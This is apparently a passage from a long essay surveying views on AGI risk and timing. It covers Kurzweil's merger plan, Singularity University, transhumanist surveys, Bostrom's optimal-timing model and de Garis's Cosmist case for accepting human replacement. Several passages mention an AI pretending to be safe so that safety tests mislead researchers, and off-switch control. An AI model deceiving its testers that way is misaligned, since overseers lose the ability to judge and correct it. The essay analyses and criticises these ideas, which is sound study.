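Like Goertzel, Kurzweil wants people to build AGI, but he also expects them to merge with it, which would leave no separate rival to fear. He has made this case since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that book popularised "the singularity" as a name for people and machines merging in the next stage of evolution. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

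### How people would merge with machines

Kurzweil expects people to extend their brains with computers, because computing power grows exponentially and brains don't. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article, summarises his timetable. By the end of this decade, he expects the messages, photographs and videos that people leave online to allow realistic simulations of particular individuals. In the 2030s, brain–computer interfaces will add artificial parts to people's decision-making. Nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries, will do most of this, and he has said they will multiply intelligence a millionfold by 2045. According to a Cato Institute review of the new book, he calls this stage of merged thought the "Fifth Epoch".

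A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so if the process started in 2032, a person's intelligence would have to double roughly every eight months to get there by 2045. The nanobots would also pose their own danger, since any that could copy themselves might escape control and consume living matter to build more.

The biological part of a merged mind would soon make up very little of its capacity. If the machine part starts with one per cent of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, it overtakes the brain in the seventh year and is about ten thousand times larger after twenty years. Kurzweil accepts this consequence. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the new book, he expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s and asks where human decision-making will be by then.

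His question is a problem for the hope that merging will make people safe. If a machine does nearly all of a person's thinking, the person's wants and actions will depend mostly on the machine, so somebody still has to give it the right goals. Kurzweil seems to agree that merging doesn't replace alignment. He wants people to stop relying on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and to work on making AI safe and aligned with human wellbeing.

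### Whether the merger would come in time

Merging with machines can protect people from superior ones only if it happens before those machines arrive, or soon after. Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level in 2029, but he doesn't expect interfaces to begin extending people's thinking until the 2030s, or machines to do most of that thinking until late in that decade. For several years, people would live alongside separate AIs that were at least their equals. If an intelligence explosion happened in those years, the merger would come too late to protect them.

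The gap could be longer, judging by the hardware. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Palo Alto company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery. Users would inhale charged nanoparticles, much like an allergy spray, and wear a headset whose magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The headset it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

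Elon Musk's company Neuralink is further ahead, with chips in the brains of about a dozen people. The chips let paralysed patients control computers with their thoughts, but they don't make anyone more intelligent. Subsense's chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, said that some of Kurzweil's ideas "still belong to the future", according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI is already driving change faster than people can keep up. Many of them sell AI, so they may exaggerate, but nobody makes a similar claim about brain implants.

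Kurzweil could answer that the merger has already begun. He writes that "we are already a human-machine civilization", and he told the audience at Subsense that he ultimately wants to merge the smartphone with the brain, because a separate device slows people's access to AI. But a faster connection to AI is different from a merger with it, because the AI behind a phone runs on a company's computers and would keep running if its users disappeared. The same would be true of an AI reached through an early implant.

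Kurzweil could also expect AGI to speed up brain science, in line with his view that technology helps produce more technology. This might well shorten the gap. However, people would then need to trust an AI they hadn't yet merged with to design devices for their brains. Developers can also copy an AI onto new computers quickly, whereas every brain needs its own device and doctors have to test such devices on living people. Norvig's objection at the 2007 summit, that many things don't accelerate, is fairly strong here.

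Even if people merged with AI in time, they might not survive the merger. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Someone could end their own life by enhancing themselves and never know it. Kurzweil says in the same collection that expanding how people think is "the definition of humans", but this claim about the species doesn't address Schneider's question of whether the individual survives. Philosophers disagree about how much change a person can survive, so her objection doesn't refute him, but it would be unwise to irreversibly change billions of people before settling the question.

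### Why Kurzweil is still optimistic

Kurzweil takes the dangers of AI more seriously than his reputation as an enthusiast suggests. In his 2024 essay he says that people won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He gives the example of a Go program so far beyond the best human player that the player couldn't entirely follow its strategy. He therefore sees promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which seeks ways to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what people want to hear.

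Kurzweil also expects military powers to race for superintelligence, and thinks this race makes misuse and neglect of safety more likely. In 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar, California, which produced a set of principles for beneficial AI. He praises the principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than a single state or organisation.

MIRI's researchers could agree with almost all of this, yet Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic", partly because he expects AI to improve people's defences as well as create new threats. He argues that anyone facing an enemy's AI-controlled war machines would want smarter machines on their own side, and that this is the main reason the campaign to ban autonomous weapons has made little progress.

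AI that defends people well can usually be used to attack them too. Kurzweil points out that an AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack could also help an aggressor. Defensive AI is also no help if the defensive AI itself has gone wrong, which is MIRI's main worry.

Kurzweil draws more hope from the market, because every step towards superintelligence has to win customers, which gives developers strong reasons to make AI beneficial. He adds that AI is growing out of an economy that people built, and will reflect their values because "in an important sense it will *be* us".

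Customers punish faults they can see, but they are much less likely to notice an AI that is only pretending to be safe, and they may reward some faults, such as flattery. Armies and governments will also want different things from AI than families and hospitals do, and the arms race Kurzweil predicts would be an example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raises a related difficulty in the Fortune collection when he asks "aligned to whose values?" Human values include those of tyrants and fraudsters. Kurzweil's answer is to improve human institutions and distribute AI's powers broadly, which is close to Goertzel's view.

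Kurzweil also takes comfort from the Cold War. When he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, but it never came. This shows that disaster isn't certain, but not that the odds were good, because people who had survived by luck could say the same thing. Governments also kept nuclear weapons in check partly through treaties and inspections. Kurzweil welcomes recent efforts to regulate AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, but he considers fundamental AI capabilities very difficult to restrict.

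Kurzweil's optimism influenced his response in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023) explains why he didn't sign. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and that companies or nations that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He also thought a pause would delay benefits in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields. He believed people could address the signers' safety concerns "in a more tailored way".

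Kurzweil's point about rivals is a good argument against a pause that only careful developers observe. But it also describes the race he warned of a year later, and people who fear a race have a reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone. Kurzweil also had an interest in the outcome, since he had worked at Google for years. Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2016) describes him leading a team of more than 40 people there who were developing language software, including chatbots. But he held his views long before he took that job, so it can't be their origin.

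### What Singularity University taught

Kurzweil founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and announced it at the TED conference in February 2009. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reports that Kurzweil was its chancellor and that the first session would have about 40 students, housed at NASA's Ames research centre in Silicon Valley. The founders hoped for 120 the following summer. Kurzweil said that people could now apply fast-growing information technologies to problems such as disease and poverty.

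Nokia, Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech were early corporate backers of Singularity University, and Google gave it $1.5 million a year for a time. In 2014 the Center for Public Integrity's *Singularity University disavows super PACs* listed Google and Cisco among the school's funders. These companies had good reason to support a school with an encouraging message about technology.

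According to the World Economic Forum's *Singularity University*, the school's mission is to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to "humanity's grand challenges". Diamandis's favourite theme is abundance, the idea that such technologies can make scarce things like energy and clean water plentiful. In this view AI is one of the tools, whereas the Singularity Institute was asking what would happen if AI had goals of its own.

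Singularity University began as a non-profit with a ten-week summer programme, but in 2013 it became a for-profit benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to social aims. It earned money from short courses for executives. MIT Technology Review's *For $14,000, a Weeklong Firehose of Silicon Valley Kool-Aid* describes a course in "exponential leadership" whose sessions touched on longer human lives and the strong likelihood that AI would destroy large numbers of jobs. So the school was willing to teach that AI could do harm, but mainly harm that employers or governments would have to manage.

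In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the blogger Nikola Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2015), says the school "is not about the singularity and is not even a university". He argues that Khan Academy and Wikipedia educate people at much better value, and that the school's clearest success was in fuelling its own growth. He presented these criticisms at a meetup that the school itself had organised in the Netherlands. His claim that the school is not about the singularity is about right for its courses. They covered technologies that were changing business, whereas a course on the Singularity would have to cover minds that might outstrip people and their businesses.

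### Business troubles

Google stopped funding Singularity University in 2017. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University has lost Google funding* (2018) reports that the school then suspended its summer programme and dismissed 14 of about 170 staff. It also reports that a former student accused a teacher of sexual assault, that a former employee alleged discrimination, and that an executive stole more than $15,000. Vivek Wadhwa, who ran the faculty until 2013, said the school had "lost its soul" and become a "moneymaking corporation".

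In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) replied for Singularity University that the story contained errors, and that several misleading items came from the years before the company became a benefit corporation. In November 2019 the company's chief executive left and it cut about 60 jobs, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. Many of the workers heard the news at one of the company's summits in Athens.

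The company survived by doing more of what Wadhwa had complained about. It started selling online courses in August 2025, beginning with an "Exponential Primer", according to Newsfile's *Singularity University*. In 2026 Singularity University describes its business as "executive education" and claims more than 15,000 alumni in over 100 countries.

Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* describes a year-long programme with four full-day sessions, offered by Singularity University's South African partner. Executives learn what AI can do, write a strategy and rules for using it, try it on real cases, and then extend it across the company. The programme uses "governance" to mean deciding how a firm should use AI, while MIRI uses it to mean deciding whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

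The Singularity Summit, which the company acquired from the Singularity Institute in 2012, has changed in the same way. The Mail & Guardian's *Singularity Summit Returns to inspire Africa’s future this October* (2026), a sponsored article, advertises a two-day event in Johannesburg whose main sponsor is Old Mutual, an insurance and investment group. The previous year's summit drew more than 2,000 people from over 600 companies. The first speakers announced for 2026 included a cryptocurrency commentator, a woman with two bionic arms and a specialist in endurance breathing. An AI researcher was due to discuss emotional AI and people's future relationship with intelligent systems. This was probably the closest the advertised programme came to the old Summit's subject.

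### Whether the school had a position on AGI

Singularity University has mainly sold executive education. Its courses assume, more than they argue, that powerful AI is coming and that leaders should prepare to use it. Its listed experts do include Nell Watson, an AI ethicist and co-author of the 2026 book *Safer Agentic AI*, but that doesn't mean the school shares her worries about AI. The topics it advertises have much more to do with adopting AI than with the risk of extinction.

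Kurzweil's letter on the pause is probably the closest thing to an official view. PR Newswire's *Statement from Ray Kurzweil* (2023) presented it as the response of the "co-founder and board member at Singularity Group", as the company then called itself. But the letter is in the first person and gives only his own reasons.

The shared word "Singularity" made the school easy to confuse with the Singularity Institute, and Kurzweil had also helped to start the Summit that passed from the institute to the school. In 2016 Playboy called Singularity University "a research institute and think tank", perhaps only through loose wording. That description fits MIRI but hardly fits a company that sells courses. The two organisations gave almost opposite advice. The school was telling executives to embrace new technology before it overtook them, while the institute was telling AI developers not to go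 ahead until they knew how to make their machines safe.

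## Where do transhumanist associations and the Foresight Institute stand?

Transhumanist associations generally want people to develop powerful technologies while guarding against disaster, which puts them between MIRI and Singularity University. But an association's official statement can differ a good deal from its members' views, and a few well-known members wrote most of the arguments about AGI that people call transhumanist.

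### Max More and the freedom to experiment

The Extropy Institute's members expected great advances in computing, life extension and nanotechnology, and many hoped to live indefinitely. Its board closed it in 2006, saying its mission was "essentially completed". Its official principles recommended rational thinking and practical optimism, and Max More said they did not commit anyone to any particular technology or policy.

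The closest More came to a policy was the Proactionary Principle, which he formulated in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Under a strict precautionary principle, an inventor has to prove that a new technology is safe before using it. More thought this would block useful inventions and stop people from learning by trial and error. He wanted anyone proposing a restriction to judge the risks by science rather than popular fear, count the benefits people would lose, choose measures in proportion to the likely harm, and protect people's freedom to experiment.

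The principle doesn't settle whether anyone should build AGI, because the answer depends on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. A ban could be a proportionate response to a one in two chance, but if the chance were one in a million, a ban would do far more harm than good. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, and MIRI doubts they would.

### David Wood's third option

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, thinks AGI could turn out either wonderfully or terribly. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) calls the good outcome "sustainable superabundance for all" and the bad one "Catastrophic General Intelligence". He wrote the essay after attending Goertzel's Beneficial General Intelligence summit in Istanbul.

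Wood thinks people need frightening warnings about AGI but will ignore them if the only remedy requires sacrifice. Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing won't give that up easily, and will object that any attempt to steer AI "risks people dying from aging!" Wood therefore wants developers to build advanced AI that has no will of its own, doesn't act independently and reasons in ways people can inspect. His examples include the "Scientist AI" favoured by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the "Tool AI" favoured by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and possibly AI on Goertzel's ASI Chain.

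He compares safer AI to clean energy. Most people wouldn't give up cheap, dirty fuel for the climate, but they will happily switch once clean energy costs less. He hopes developers will likewise switch to safer AI without anyone having to plead with them to pause.

The analogy has two weaknesses. Customers pay for AI that can finish long jobs without help, so an AI that never acts independently may always be less useful, whereas clean electricity runs a fridge just as well as any other. A single developer who kept building dangerous AI might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a few power stations that still burn coal do limited damage. Wood admits that he has oversimplified. He expects powerful interests to resist the change, finds it hard to draw the line between safe and dangerous AI, and says transparency and lack of autonomy are "not silver bullets".

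In June 2023, Wood disagreed with More about the size of the risk. More had taken a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving, and has an alien morality. He thought all eight had to hold for AI to threaten humanity's existence, so he multiplied their probabilities and got a very small number. Wood replied that people should add probabilities rather than multiply them, because there are many routes to catastrophe: an AI could have a design flaw, fall to hackers, meet a situation its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs.

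Multiplying probabilities is right for the steps along one route to disaster, but each separate route raises the total risk. If there are four independent routes, each with a 6 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 22 per cent. Wood is right that More's list describes only some of the routes. For instance, an AI that obeys a murderous person could cause disaster without deceit or an alien morality.

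Wood had listed his own minimum conditions that March. He imagined software that can influence the world, can reach equipment capable of serious harm, behaves in ways people may not foresee, anticipates their countermeasures, and acts too quickly or stealthily for them to switch it off in time. The software doesn't have to be conscious or improve itself suddenly. He also asked those who, like Kurzweil, expect to stay in control by merging with machines whether human understanding could speed up as fast as software that isn't confined to a skull.

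Wood rejects both stopping AI development and rushing ahead. He would let people make mistakes that cause local harm and learn from them, as More wants, but would regulate much more strictly where a mistake could ruin the whole world. The distinction is sensible, but it helps only if regulators can tell the two kinds of mistake apart in advance.

### The World Transhumanist Association and its members

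Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now Humanity+, in 1998. Its Transhumanist Declaration treats reducing existential risk as urgent, but it doesn't quantify the danger from AGI or specify when developers should stop. More and Bostrom could therefore both help write it, and Goertzel, who rejects the Scary Idea, could chair Humanity+ without contradicting it. The association also published an official FAQ, Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), with entries on whether to ban dangerous technologies and whether superintelligent machines would threaten unenhanced people.

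The Declaration also supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces one line of work on the moral treatment of AI partly to transhumanists. Bostrom and his colleagues later used the term "mind crime" for shutting down a simulation that contains conscious minds. The Declaration implies that people could seriously harm AGI, while MIRI and its critics mostly argue about what AGI might do to people.

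James Hughes, who ran the WTA for several years, surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, and more than 1,100 responded. Hughes (2007) writes in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that one aim was to find ten statements people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. He chose the ten that members agreed with most. A person who accepted half of them would probably count as a transhumanist, and this rule correctly identified 96 per cent of the transhumanists in the survey.

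The WTA released its third survey in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, was struck that almost a third of members expected new technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He concluded that many of them were happy to promote technologies they thought would have terrible results.

Hughes ran another survey in 2013, this time of the audience of the IEET, the think tank he also directed. Nearly half of the more than 400 respondents called themselves "technoprogressive", meaning people who want both technological progress and a fair society. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports the answers about the Singularity.

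| Survey | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| WTA, 2004–2005 | Being open to new technology gives people a better chance of turning it to their advantage than banning it | 94% |
| WTA, 2004–2005 | The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including artificial intellects | 81% |
| WTA, figure published in 2005 | Robots that think and feel like humans, and aren't a threat to them, should have human rights | 70% |
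| WTA, released in 2008 | New technology will cause abrupt, cataclysmic change worldwide by 2040 | Almost a third |
| WTA, released in 2008 | Humans and posthumans will be able to live together in one society | 46% |
| IEET, 2013 | New technology will cause abrupt, cataclysmic change worldwide by 2050 | 52% of people who supported singularitarianism, 31% of others |
| IEET, 2013 | Robots that think and feel like humans, and aren't a threat to them, should have human rights | 81% of technoprogressives, 54% of others |

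The 94 per cent result is the closest of these to a vote on a halt, but it is still not very close, because Hughes asked about new technology in general. Someone open to new technology can still make an exception for superintelligence. None of these questions is about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The robot question is about robots stipulated to be harmless, so it measures sympathy for machines and provides little evidence of confidence in them.

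Reynolds probably reads too much into "cataclysmic". The word usually implies disaster, but a member might have used it for any violent break with the past, including one that left people much better off. He also infers from the 46 per cent figure that most members foresaw serious conflict with posthumans, although some of the other 54 per cent may have been unsure. Still, the results suggest that many members expected great upheaval, so it is hard to dismiss transhumanists as people who think technology brings only good things.

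They also disagreed about the Singularity itself. Almost half of the 2013 respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, while a quarter supported only transhumanism. Only about half of the supporters of singularitarianism expected an abrupt upheaval by 2050, so even they didn't clearly agree on what they were supporting. The respondents had chosen to answer, and 91 per cent of the technoprogressives among them were men, so the figures are a rough guide to one small community. A 2009 poll of IEET's readers is even less useful. About 6 per cent chose the statement that a singularity was certain before mid-century, but IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* warned that the software showed only how popular each statement was compared with the others.

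### Democratic control at the IEET

Hughes came close to setting out an institutional position for the IEET alongside his 2013 results. He accepted that AI, brain science and robotics would advance rapidly, and that people should prepare for the dangers. But he wanted elected governments to make the technology safe and share its benefits, rather than trust one good superintelligence to protect everyone from bad ones. He noted that left-wingers were wary of singularitarianism because it appealed to libertarians such as the investor Peter Thiel and Singularity University's Peter Diamandis, who in his view dismissed inequality and climate change as problems the Singularity would solve.

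Hughes thought people overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff because they had inherited religious ideas about the end of the world. He expected many smaller effects to accumulate instead, which would give democracies time to respond. He may have been right about the takeoff, but his explanation isn't evidence for it, because people can believe something for bad reasons and still be correct. The argument about machines that improve machines doesn't depend on religion.

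Hughes was better on the practical problems of control. He asked whether his readers would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts against weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked about installing internet off switches, which might contain a dangerous AI but would also help governments like China's to silence people. MIRI now proposes an off switch for advanced AI and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres, so it has to answer both questions, which Hughes left open. He found that every group among his respondents wanted the IEET to give global catastrophic risks a higher priority.

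### From nanotechnology to AI safety grants

The Foresight Institute had to decide how to treat a dangerous technology long before AGI seemed close. In 1986 its co-founder Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Drexler hoped they would cure diseases and make goods very cheap, but he also warned that machines able to copy themselves might get loose and destroy life on Earth. Foresight encouraged the research rather than campaigning for a ban, and it published safety guidelines against building machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

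Foresight has taken a similar approach to AI, with safety grants in areas such as computer security, cryptography, brain technology and cooperation among many AIs and people. This work would be most useful in a world with many competing AIs, none far ahead of the rest, which is roughly the future Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky. Secure computers would help much less against a single system vastly cleverer than the people who designed them. Foresight presumably sees some danger in AI, since it funds safety research, but the grants don't show how great its staff think the danger is.

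The Lifeboat Foundation, a smaller non-profit, also wants to encourage science while helping humanity survive its dangers. It proposes a separate "shield" against each of many threats, from asteroids and engineered viruses to unfriendly AI. Its large advisory boards include people with very different views of AGI, so membership is weak evidence of what someone believes.

### What a year's delay costs

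More's principle requires people to count the harm a restriction would do, and the greatest harm from restricting AGI may be lost lives. If AGI could cure every disease and stop ageing, millions of people who might have been saved would die each year without it.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7 per cent, die each year. Suppose that AGI would either kill everyone or immediately end death. Then 0.7 per cent of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay, while reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 1 per cent of them on average. Considering only these lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. For example, if a year's delay cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, it would save 82 million people on average, while 60 million would die during the delay.

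The true threshold is somewhat lower, because people who die during the delay lose nothing by it if the AGI would have killed them anyway. If the risk is around 50 per cent, the delay has to reduce it by only about 0.4 percentage points. Waiting would also lead to fewer avoidable deaths if AGI could prevent only some deaths, which seems likely because it couldn't stop every accident or murder.

This calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survived. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, while reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of it. Almost any delay that made AGI safer would then be worthwhile. Bostrom reached this conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper about the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems.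 Each moment of delay loses a huge number of these possible lives, but extinction would lose them all, so he thought that people who cared about future lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what timing would be best for people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

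He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so a person who stayed that healthy could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it gives people a longer expected life when

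(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure matters less than it seems because it compares launching now with never launching. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. It is more useful to ask how long to wait, and Bostrom's answer to that is much less extreme.

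In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. The best policy is to wait until the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed of safety progress. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at one in 40 and *m*₁ at one in 1,400. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19 per cent. His formula gives these waiting times:

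| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 5% | Launch at once | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon finishes most of the work. They are also often short when it is very slow, because people would die waiting for little improvement. Waits are long when research moves at a speed in between, especially when the starting risk is high.

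Bostrom's death rate probably makes these waits too short. His rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. At that rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would be dead after nine years, compared with fewer than a tenth at the present rate. If the death rate in the model were 0.7 per cent, the best choice would be to wait until the risk was about 6 per cent instead of 19. That would take about 20 years instead of nine if the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year. But 0.7 per cent is too low for a long delay, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years.

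Bostrom also considers what would change how long people should wait for superintelligence. People who care less about the distant future than the near future should usually wait longer, because they put less weight on living for centuries. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should wait less. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from getting it sooner. If a treatment for ageing didn't depend on superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting, and a delay of 50 years could be sensible for those who expected to live through it.

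Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists but before anyone has fully deployed it, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing near the end, usually for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy depends on the tests being informative. If an AI can pretend to be safe, as MIRI fears, researchers may hurry towards AGI and then learn much less from the pause than he hopes.

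Someone would also have to call the pause and make it last. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, but admits that present leads are only a few months long. He worries that a pause imposed by governments could exempt their armies, drive the work underground or become permanent. Chips and methods might also improve during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. These dangers are real, but they depend on the kind of pause, and a well-monitored international agreement would avoid some of them. He agrees that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

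Bostrom is also clear that he has left out future people. In the opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse the question from their perspective too, but that this "might never get done". He told readers in the comments that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was correct, or that he would endorse it overall. The 2026 paper therefore doesn't show that he has abandoned his 2003 view. The two papers answer different questions, and their conclusions differ mostly because of which people each one counts.

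Counting future people doesn't justify waiting for ever, because humanity could destroy itself by other means during the delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from AGI. For example, other dangers might carry a 30 per cent chance of extinction per century, or about 0.35 per cent a year, which superintelligence would remove. If safety research cut the risk from AGI by a tenth each year, waiting would stop helping once that risk fell to about 3 or 4 per cent. That threshold is far below the 19 per cent in Bostrom's model, which also counts the deaths of people now alive during each year of waiting.

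Binder also noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be good for humanity. Better safety techniques could then put humanity in more danger, because a selfish developer who would have held back at a risk of 99 per cent might go ahead if the techniques reduced it to 50.

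## Who accepts that AI might replace humanity?

All of these calculations count human extinction as a loss. A few writers deny that it would be a loss, or think something could make up for it. They can agree with MIRI about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and still want people to build it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out an early and influential version of this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years, and thought they would eventually displace humanity. This didn't alarm him, because he regarded them as humanity's children. People pass on culture as well as genes, and he thought machines could carry on the culture without the genes and improve much faster than human bodies can. He thought some people might join the machines by having their minds copied into computers.

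The comparison with children makes replacement sound gentler than it might be. Parents can usually count on their children not to kill them, and they give way because they grow old and die anyway, whereas a species doesn't have to die out.

### De Garis's war over the artilects

Hugo de Garis, who led a research group that was trying to build artificial brains, expected the handover to AI to start a war. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. He bases this figure on physics: if components shrink until each atom stores one bit, an object the size of an apple could hold about a trillion trillion bits. He adds that a quantum computer with *N* bits can often do 2ᴺ operations in the time an ordinary computer does one. This is misleading, because reading the answer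 gives only one result, and quantum computers are much faster only at certain kinds of problem.

His story begins with household robots. Owners replace them every few years and notice that each model is cleverer than the last. Eventually millions of people wonder whether to let robots become more intelligent than humans, and they divide into two camps.

The Cosmists want to build artilects and treat the project almost as a religion. They think it would be a "cosmic tragedy" to stop at the human level. The Terrans want humans to remain the dominant species. They argue that nobody could be sure artilects wouldn't kill everyone, since an artilect might care as little about people as people care about a mosquito, and that the risk is zero only if nobody builds one.

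De Garis doubts that governments would stop the work early, because the United States and China would each fear the other's robot soldiers. In his scenario, the Terrans attack when the Cosmists get close to succeeding, reasoning that killing millions of Cosmists is better than risking the whole species. He expects this war in the second half of the century and thinks it will kill billions of people, which he calls "gigadeath". He gets this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars from the Napoleonic Wars to 2100. That is weak evidence, because a handful of enormous wars determine the shape of the curve, and the next one need not be larger.

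In an interview with Vice, he rejected the idea of a war between humans and machines, arguing that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. His own scenario therefore requires slow progress, because neither camp would have time to raise an army if an intelligence explosion took only a few weeks.

*Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) describes a third group, the Cyborgists, who want to become artilects themselves. De Garis thinks it is naive to expect them to prevent the war, because that would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He imagines a mother who adds a tiny grain of advanced computing material to her baby's brain. The child then uses about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts, and in his view she has in effect killed her baby. Terrans would become more paranoid because they couldn't easily tell such cyborgs from people. Kurzweil's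 plan to merge with machines has a milder form of this problem, since the machine part would soon do most of the thinking.

### Why de Garis sides with the Cosmists

De Garis describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. For about ten years he presented the case for each side without choosing between them, until his friends called him a hypocrite.

De Garis explains his choice with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago, when it has only single-celled life. The alien alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex, which means there will never be plants, animals or Beethoven. De Garis thinks this would be a tragedy, even though complex creatures went on to eat vast numbers of bacteria. He thinks artilects might similarly create things that people are too limited to appreciate, even if billions of people died as a result.

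The story is a good argument for letting more complex life develop, but a poor one for sacrificing existing life. Bacteria have no plans or hopes to lose, and they survived the arrival of animals and still vastly outnumber them.

De Garis writes that Cosmists will consider one artilect "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. By that valuation, a one in 100 trillion chance of creating a single artilect would justify killing all eight billion people alive. Such an extreme conclusion is a good reason to distrust the valuation.

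He is uneasy about his own position. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he is horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He wrote the book partly so that humanity could stop the Cosmists in time, if that was what most people wanted. But he continued his research because he thought human-level AI was decades away and robots could first take over a lot of boring and dangerous work.

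De Garis often asked lecture audiences to vote on whether they were Cosmists. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. People who attend a talk about godlike machines aren't typical, and it is easy to accept human extinction when it seems distant. Still, the votes suggest that more than a few eccentrics hold this view.

### His attack on the transhumanists

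In August 2012 the magazine of Humanity+ published an essay in which de Garis called the Singularity Institute and transhumanists in general delusional about controlling such machines. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarises his five arguments:

- People aren't intelligent enough to anticipate the motives of a mind trillions of times greater than their own, so it is ridiculous to expect it to stay friendly however it changes itself.
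- Artilects will be too complex to understand. Their builders will have to run them to find out what they do, and by then it may be too late.
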